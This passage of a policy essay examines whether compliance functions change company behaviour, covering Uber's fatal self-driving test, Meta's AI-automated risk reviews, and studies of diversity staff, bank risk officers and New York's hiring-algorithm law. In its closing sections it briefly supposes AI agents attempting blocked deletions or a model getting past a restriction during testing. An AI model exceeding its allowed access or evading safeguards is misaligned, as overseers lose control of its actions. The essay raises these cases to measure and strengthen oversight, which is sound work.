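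That left the driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone. Uber's policy was to dismiss drivers for using a phone at the wheel. A camera in each car recorded the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually did so only after a report that somebody had broken a rule. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 drivers who had broken the phone policy and dismissed only nine of them. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked the Tempe driver's recordings before the crash.

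About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second person in each car, which allowed it to run more cars. A safety manager outside the operations department could have asked what would happen if the remaining driver stopped paying attention.

Ordinary compliance staff could have done some of this work. A controls tester who watched 25 randomly chosen trips a week would have had a good chance of finding that phone use was common, without knowing anything about self-driving software. But the tester would have needed access to the recordings and a manager willing to slow down the tests. An engineer would have had to decide whether it was safe to switch off Volvo's automatic emergency braking.

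The investigators attributed the crash mainly to the driver's distraction. They found that Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision also contributed, along with weak state oversight and the actions of the pedestrian, who had taken drugs that may have affected her judgement. Nobody can therefore know whether a safety manager would have prevented the crash, and one with little authority might have lost the argument about the second person in the car.

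Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash and resumed them nine months later, at lower speeds and with two people in each car. By then it had a separate safety department, led by someone with long experience in safety management, and had moved the training and operational safety teams there from operations. Any employee could now ask for testing to stop, although someone else would still make the decision. Uber could have made most of these changes before anyone died, since adding a second person and a separate department required no new technology.

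### Meta's product reviews

Meta required its reviewers to sign off on products until it automated much of their work. A 2019 settlement with the FTC requires Meta, then called Facebook, to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch and document its decisions. It also requires Meta to have compliance officers whom only an independent board committee can remove. These officers have stronger job protection than most compliance staff, but it covers only the few people at the top, not the hundreds of employees who might review products.

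Meta's updates used to need approval from those risk assessors before they could reach billions of users, according to *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, a report by Allyn and Bond (2025) for the US broadcaster NPR. Internal documents showed that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would complete a questionnaire and usually get an "instant decision" from an AI system, which would list the risks and what the team had to do about them. The team would then confirm for itself that it had met those requirements. People would still review some projects, such as those involving new risks, but no longer by default.

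Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and that it audited decisions made without a human assessor. But the documents showed that it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, said that most product managers and engineers "are not privacy experts" and that the company judges product teams partly on how fast they launch. He said earlier self-assessments had sometimes become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks.

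Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, was more positive. She thought automation could reduce duplicated work, because people can review only so much in a given time, but she wanted humans to check the systems.

Privacy staff were central to the new process. *Meta's risk evolution*, a June 2025 IAPP discussion (Fennessy and Sherman, 2025), covers why privacy review had worked well as the basis for Meta's broader risk management. Sherman was Meta's deputy chief privacy officer. Like many companies, Meta was building on its privacy assessments, but it was doing so on a very large scale, and software would now make most of the routine decisions.

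In October 2025, Meta cut an undisclosed number of jobs in its risk organisation. Michel Protti, its chief compliance and privacy officer for product, wrote in an internal memo that the company had moved from manual reviews to a more consistent automated process and that "we don't need as many roles in some areas" (Shibu (2025), *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, citing Business Insider). Privacy teams have been shrinking elsewhere too, but Meta attributed its cuts to automation.

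Meta gave a fuller public account in March 2026. Protti's *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* describes an AI system that fills in forms, finds the relevant legal requirements and looks for problems while engineers are still writing code. The system usually does a "first pass", then experts check its accuracy and concentrate on the most novel and serious cases. Protti argues that this applies Meta's standards more consistently and gives experts more time for difficult problems.

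Both benefits are plausible. Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year, and a person reading the fortieth questionnaire of the week may well miss something that software would catch. A problem found before the code is finished is also easier to fix, and a product team is less likely to resist a change that takes an hour than one that delays a launch.

The main difficulty is that experts can concentrate on novel cases only if the system flags them as novel. A team might describe a new feature as a small change to who can message whom, without mentioning that it lets adults contact children they do not know. An expert on child safety might notice this at once, but she will not read the questionnaire if the system classifies the change as routine.

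### Twelve hazards in 30,000 reviews

Invented figures can illustrate the possible effect of such mistakes. Suppose a company conducts 30,000 reviews a year and one project in 500 contains a serious hazard, which makes 60 dangerous projects. If the system wrongly classifies a fifth of them as routine, 12 launch without expert review.

Audits might not reveal this. Suppose the system decides 27,000 of the cases by itself, and auditors recheck a random 5% of those. Each of the 12 dangerous projects would have a 5% chance of being in the sample, so the auditors would find fewer than one a year on average. In more than half of years, they would find none and could honestly tell the board that they had found no serious mistakes.

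The old system would have missed hazards too. If human reviewers, rushing through all 30,000 cases, had overlooked a third of the 60 hazards, 20 would have reached users. Under the new system, experts with more time might overlook only six of the 48 hazards sent to them. Those six and the 12 they never see would make 18, so automation would be slightly safer. But if the human reviewers had overlooked only a fifth, 12 hazards would have reached users, and automation would have made things worse.

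Meta has not published figures that would show which of these is closer to the truth. Protti does not give an error rate or say how many first passes an expert checks. If experts carefully check all of them, few hazards should get through, but the company would save much less time. The models have also improved considerably since NPR's report, so the system may now miss far fewer hazards.

Meta could measure this by writing a few hundred test proposals with known hazards and giving them to both the AI system and human reviewers working under the old rules. Some of the hazards would have to be hard to spot from the questionnaire, as real ones often are. Experts could also review a sample of real proposals that the system had already decided, without seeing its decisions. Including extra cases from sensitive areas such as child safety would reveal more of the rare, serious mistakes than a purely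 random sample would.

The company could also publish how many launches its reviewers delayed, changed or blocked each year before and after automation. A fall alone would be hard to interpret, because teams might be fixing problems earlier, as Protti says they can. But if the system also missed more hazards in the test proposals while reviewers blocked fewer launches, the reviewers would probably have lost some of their power to protect users.

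## Whether compliance functions change what companies do

The Boeing, Uber and Meta cases each show how oversight can work or fail inside one company, but they became public largely because something went wrong or somebody leaked documents. To learn whether compliance staff usually make a difference, researchers have to compare many companies. They have done this for workplace discrimination, pollution, workplace safety and banking, with mixed results. There is very little such research on AI.

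### Why simple comparisons mislead

Suppose a researcher studies 200 companies. Half are careful and have two accidents a year each, and the other half are careless and have six each. Compliance programmes have no effect on accidents in this example, but careful managers like them, so 80 of the careful companies set one up, compared with only 20 of the careless ones.

The researcher will still find that companies with a programme average 2.8 accidents a year and companies without one average 5.2. But companies choose whether to have a programme, and the ones that choose it may have been better run all along. Because of this selection problem, the difference does not show that the programmes prevent nearly half of all accidents.

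The error can also go the other way. Companies often hire compliance staff after a scandal, so a researcher who compares them with other companies at that point may find that compliance departments and scandals are correlated.

One remedy is to compare the same company before and after it sets up a programme, which removes the effect of any difference between companies that stays constant. But a new chief executive who cares about safety may hire a compliance officer and replace dangerous machinery in the same year, and researchers will then attribute some of the machinery's effect to the officer. It is better to study companies that set up a programme only because a new law forced them to. Such cases are rare, but there is one in banking.

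### Who became a manager at 708 workplaces

Larger American employers must report to the federal government every year how many women and minorities they employ at each level. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) matched these reports for 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002 with telephone interviews in which personnel managers said which of seven diversity measures their workplace had adopted and when. It then estimated how the odds that a manager was a white woman, a black woman or a black man changed at a workplace after it adopted each measure, controlling for factors such as its size and the local labour market.

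| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee or task force | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
| Mentoring | No clear change | +24% | No clear change |
| Networking programme | +8% | No clear change | −9% |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | No clear change | −8% |
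| Diversity training for managers | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |

The committees, the full-time staff and the affirmative action plans all make a particular person or group responsible for progress. That person or group reviews the numbers regularly and, under an affirmative action plan, also sets written goals for the year. Kalev and colleagues argue that when everyone shares responsibility for diversity but no one has it as their main job, managers go back to meeting their production targets. Training, the most popular measure after affirmative action plans, did little by itself, though it worked better for white women where someone was also responsible for results.

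The percentages make the changes look larger than they were, because the starting points were so low. In a typical workplace that created a diversity committee, black women went from 1.4% of managers to 1.8%. Kalev and colleagues also could not see who reached the top, because the government's "management" category included everyone from executives to fairly junior managers.

Outside enforcement also had an effect. After a discrimination lawsuit, the odds rose by about 15% for white women and 3% to 5% for the other two groups. Federal contractors must follow affirmative action rules, but the government reviewed compliance at only 32% of those in the study. A review raised the odds for white women and black men by about 8%. Becoming a contractor produced no such gains.

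These results are fairly robust to the selection problem. They held when the researchers looked only at workplaces that ever adopted a given measure, and when they tried to account for events, such as a threatened lawsuit, that might have led an employer both to adopt a measure and to promote more women. Another weakness is that some managers had to recall decisions from decades earlier, but the main findings also held when the researchers dropped the years before 1990.

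The study counted diversity staff only if they did the job full time, so it doesn't directly support adding AI to a privacy officer's existing duties. The results for diversity committees offer some encouragement, because committees had the largest effects for women and their members usually had other jobs. These committees brought together people from different departments, much like Mastercard's AI council.

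The bigger difference is that a diversity committee could measure its results by checking every January whether the company had more women managers than the year before. An AI committee that prevents an agent from deleting a database will have no similar figure to check, because the deletion never happens.

### Pollution and workplace safety

Regulators cannot inspect every factory constantly, so they sometimes encourage companies to police themselves. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used data on US industrial facilities covered by the federal Clean Air Act to examine when companies that promise to do this follow through. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. Facilities that made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment were less likely to keep it, perhaps because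 their managers mainly wanted the threat to go away.

Facilities with a history of breaking the rules were also less likely to keep their promises. An earlier paper by the same researchers found something similar in a self-policing programme run by the US Environmental Protection Agency. Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) reports that facilities that committed to self-police went on to have fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, but the evidence was strong only for those with clean records. The researchers found no sign of improvement among facilities with worse records.

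This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes a compliance programme will reform a careless company. It also shows the selection problem, because the facilities volunteered, and those with clean records may already have been improving when they joined. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

Frontier developers' safety frameworks were voluntary promises of this kind until California and the EU attached legal duties to them. A company that wrote its framework before any law required it is more like the facilities that kept their promises. But close inspection also helped, and nobody was inspecting the developers closely when they made their promises.

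Evidence on general ethics programmes is weaker still. *Ethical Compliance Programs and Corporate Illegality* (McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers, 2002) compared large American companies' programmes, including codes of conduct and ethics training, with their records of workplace safety violations. Companies with more complete programmes did not have fewer violations, and some signs suggested that companies used the programmes for show. This was not an entirely fair test, because ethics courses mostly cover topics such as bribes and conflicts of interest, not workplace safety. The records also include only the violations that inspectors found, and companies that had been in trouble may have built larger programmes in response.

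Compliance systems for a particular set of rules do somewhat better. They list a company's legal obligations, assign people to meet them, and track whether they do. *Compliance Management Systems: Do They Make a Difference?* (Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash, 2021) reviews the research, which links these systems to better compliance in some settings. The effects are generally modest and seem to depend a good deal on managers' commitment, which is difficult to measure and may be why a company has a good system in the first place.

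### Risk officers and bank losses

Banks are a closer match for AI safety than factories or personnel departments, because in both, the losses that matter most are rare and very large. Before the 2007–2008 financial crisis, many banks had a chief risk officer whose job was to prevent such losses.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored 72 large US bank holding companies (companies that own banks) on how much power each one's risk officer seemed to have. The score reflected whether the officer was an executive, whether he or she was among the company's five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also reflected whether the board's risk committee met often and had an independent member who had worked in finance.

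The study used large falls in a bank's share price as a proxy for bank failure, because waiting for banks to fail was not feasible. It took the worst 5% of trading days in each year, about 13 days, and calculated the bank's average share price fall on those days. The average across all banks and years was 4.7%.

Banks with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and smaller falls on their worst days during the crisis. For a bank scoring one standard deviation above the average, a fairly large but not unusual difference, those falls were about 11% smaller. Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, the reduction was between 5% and 13%, depending on the method. A 13% reduction would turn an average fall of 4.7% into one of about 4.1%, which is useful but would not save a bank that had made a very bad bet.

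It is also unclear how the risk officers achieved this. They may have kept their banks from buying too many mortgage-backed securities, which were at the centre of the crisis. At first, banks with strong risk officers seemed to hold fewer of these securities, but the link disappeared once Ellul and Yerramilli accounted more carefully for bank size.

The researchers address a selection problem, which is that a cautious bank might both avoid risky loans and pay its risk officer well. Evidence suggests that banks' attitudes to risk change slowly. Banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions in the following years, and they did not strengthen them any more than other banks did. The researchers therefore also compared each bank with itself over time, and still found lower risk after its score rose. But a bank could become more cautious after a bad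 year, and then both avoid risky loans and strengthen its risk function. Further tests suggested that this was not the whole explanation, although the researchers consider it very difficult to separate the effect of the risk function from the effect of the bank's own caution.

### When the law made banks appoint a risk officer

Congress accidentally created a better test after the crisis. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required publicly traded bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. Some already had them, but others set them up because the law required it, so having them is much weaker evidence of how cautious those companies were.

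*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It first compared banks that the law forced to act with banks that had complied before it passed. It then compared banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it, which are similar except that the law does not apply to the smaller ones.

Neither comparison showed that a risk committee or a chief risk officer reduced risk, and one gave weak evidence that the officers increased it. Risk fell across the banks after the law passed, whether or not a bank had just appointed an officer, so other parts of the law or the end of the crisis may have caused the decline.

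The study covered only 94 banks, so few can have been close to the $50 billion threshold, and the researchers could have missed a modest benefit. They also counted anyone with an executive title containing the word "risk", because public documents do not show whether the person had the expertise and the direct reporting line to the chief executive that the law requires.

That last point may explain why the two banking studies disagree. Ellul and Yerramilli used a broader definition, under which every bank in their sample had a chief risk officer by 2008. Much of the variation in their score therefore came from how senior and well paid the officer was, and from the board's risk committee. Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured only whether the post existed. The studies suggest that creating a post does little, but that having a powerful person in it may do some good. The second conclusion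 still depends on solving the selection problem.

They also cite Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, who found that banks used more derivatives, a risky kind of financial contract, after hiring a chief risk officer. Pernell and colleagues attribute this to "moral licensing", in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to take risks afterwards. Engineers on a product team may likewise feel less need to worry about safety once the company has hired an AI governance lead to do so.

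On this evidence, copying the banking rule and making every large company appoint an AI officer would probably change little by itself. The powers that come with the job, such as a required sign-off and protection from dismissal, would matter more.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, is the best-studied attempt to make companies check their AI systems. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen job candidates or choose whom to promote must have an independent auditor test the tool for race and sex bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

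For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. The students found 18 reports and 13 notices.

An outsider cannot tell from a missing audit report whether an employer is breaking the law. The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and the employer decides whether its own tool does that. A company whose recruiters glance at the software's scores before choosing candidates may reasonably conclude that the law does not cover it, and that conclusion also suits the company. An employer with no audit report may therefore have no such tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

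Auditors compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it picks 40% of men and 34% of women, the ratio is 0.85. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and almost every published audit reported a higher ratio. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result could also have stopped using the tool, which would be a success for the law, or decided that the law did not apply after all and published nothing.

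Enforcement was weak. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller's office, found that the city department responsible relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. The low number is unsurprising because rejected candidates rarely know that software was involved, and most of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

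Neither study measured whether hiring became fairer, so the law could have had benefits they missed. The law also concerns bias, not safety. But it shows what can happen when a company decides for itself whether a rule applies and nobody checks. The company would normally ask its compliance staff and lawyers, and if they say the rule doesn't apply, their employer avoids an audit fee and possible embarrassment.

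The new laws on frontier AI leave less to argue about. Whether California's law applies, for example, depends largely on the number of computing operations used to train a model. Parts of the European code are more like Local Law 144, such as the rule that exempts a model from outside testing if the developer itself judges it to be about as safe as earlier ones.

### Responsible AI work in industry

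There is more research on how people inside companies try to make AI systems fair, transparent and safe, work known in the field as responsible AI. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of this work published between 2019 and August 2025.

The work has become more regular. In the earlier studies, it often depended on an enthusiast. Developers discovered biases by chance or raised them in casual conversation, and some were told to respond to public embarrassments instead of looking for problems. Since about 2023, researchers have more often found companies with specialist posts, set procedures for testing fairness and standard documents describing their models. Some companies keep internal databases of failures that users report, and a few practitioners now have good documentation as one of their performance targets.

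This resembles what happened in privacy, where a task that junior managers once handled became a profession, but it does not settle whether the products improved. Many practitioners still lack training and support from their employers, and the tools and guidelines they receive often do not fit their product. A general fairness toolkit, for example, may be of little help to someone testing a medical chatbot. Practitioners also struggle to keep documents up to date when the model changes every few weeks, and it is often unclear who should update them. Some fear that documentation will become a compliance exercise and no longer help them think about the system.

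A few studies looked at companies in finance, recruitment and healthcare, where laws on discrimination and privacy already applied. These companies tended to formally require fairness testing, which signalled that they cared about it, but they rarely provided systematic help or staff who knew how to do it. This is close to what Edelman's theory of symbolic compliance predicts.

McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, heard similar complaints from 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, all at organisations where AI was already part of the main business. Ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility, and ten said they had to take other companies' compliance on trust. Thirteen thought companies were rushing to use AI without properly considering the risks. Two mentioned financial pressure on auditors to approve what they were auditing. The researchers recruited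 participants through their own contacts, and none was a machine-learning engineer, so the numbers should not be taken as typical of the industry. But a deployer that buys an agent from a supplier also has to take the supplier's compliance on trust, perhaps with only a certificate from the supplier as evidence.

The main weakness of this research is that it relies largely on people's accounts of their own work. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews are a good way to learn why a form is annoying or who ignores it, but a poor way to learn whether it prevented any harm, because the person who completed it usually does not know.

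The trend may also partly reflect a change in who was interviewed. More recent studies often covered different people at different companies, and a company with a proper procedure may be more willing to let researchers in. One exception is a study in which researchers interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners thought the people around them had started taking AI ethics more seriously, but that is an impression, not a measure of what their companies built. Five of the nine people who wrote the review work at Microsoft, which gives them useful knowledge of the subject but also some stake in how the industry looks, although their conclusions are hardly flattering to it.

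### From common failures to rare ones

Oversight seems to have worked best where outsiders checked the company and somebody inside it was clearly responsible. Employers promoted more women after lawsuits and government reviews, and factories kept their promises when inspectors were watching. In New York City, where outsiders did little, few employers produced even the paperwork. The person responsible also seems to need some standing in the company, judging by the difference between a highly paid risk officer and one a bank appointed because it had to.

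These conditions probably carry over quite well to deployers. Their agents will make many small mistakes, such as sending an email to the wrong customer or attempting a deletion that the system blocks. A named person can count these each month and see whether they become less common. The outside check is mostly missing, since no regulator reviews an ordinary company's coding agents. Customers and insurers could provide some of that check, for example by asking for test results before they sign a contract.

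Rare and severe harm is a much harder case, partly because nobody could tell from the accident record whether oversight was working. Suppose there are 12 frontier developers, each with a 1% chance of a catrastrophe in any year, and six of them halve that risk by introducing excellent oversight. Over ten years, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.3 among those six and 0.6 among the others. There is about a 40% chance that none of the 12 has a catastrophe, in which case companies with and without good oversight would have the same record. If one catastrophe did happen, there is about a one in three chance that it would be at a company with good oversight.

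Kalev and colleagues could detect fairly small effects because they had more than 16,000 yearly observations of an outcome that every workplace reports. Frontier AI will never provide that many observations, and the first few could be disasters.

As a partial solution, an AI regulator could track near misses, much as the banking researchers used the worst trading days. Examples include a model getting past a restriction during a test or a safeguard failing for an hour before anyone noticed. Near misses happen often enough to count, and a company could make someone responsible for reducing them.

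A company that looks harder for near misses will find more of them, so a rising number may mean that oversight is improving. Regulators would have to judge how hard each company was looking as well as what it found, or they would punish the most honest companies. Near misses may also have different causes from catastrophes. Tightening access tokens would prevent many everyday accidents but would do little to stop a user from persuading a model to explain how to make a biological weapon. Bank share prices had a similar flaw, because they can stay steady for years while a bank builds up a risk that investors have not noticed.

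Enforcement is also harder when the harm is rare. A government reviewing a contractor could compare the number of women managers with the number of qualified women in the area. An official reviewing a frontier developer mostly has to judge the company's tests and safeguards before any harm has occurred. The easiest way is to inspect documents, which is how the FTC's assessors came to rely on what Google and Facebook told them. An official who can run some tests on the model, or send someone who can, is closer to the factory inspector in Short and Toffel's research.

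Companies could run experiments on less dangerous systems to test whether stronger compliance review makes a difference. A large deployer that plans to introduce 200 internal agents this year could randomly choose 100 for a full hazard analysis, with a compliance officer empowered to delay the launch, and give the rest its usual questionnaire. After six months, it could compare how often the agents in each group had tried to do something they should not have. Random choice would remove the selection problem, because careful teams would be equally likely to end up in either group. The company would have to leave out any agent that could do serious damage, since it could not responsibly give such an agent the weaker review.
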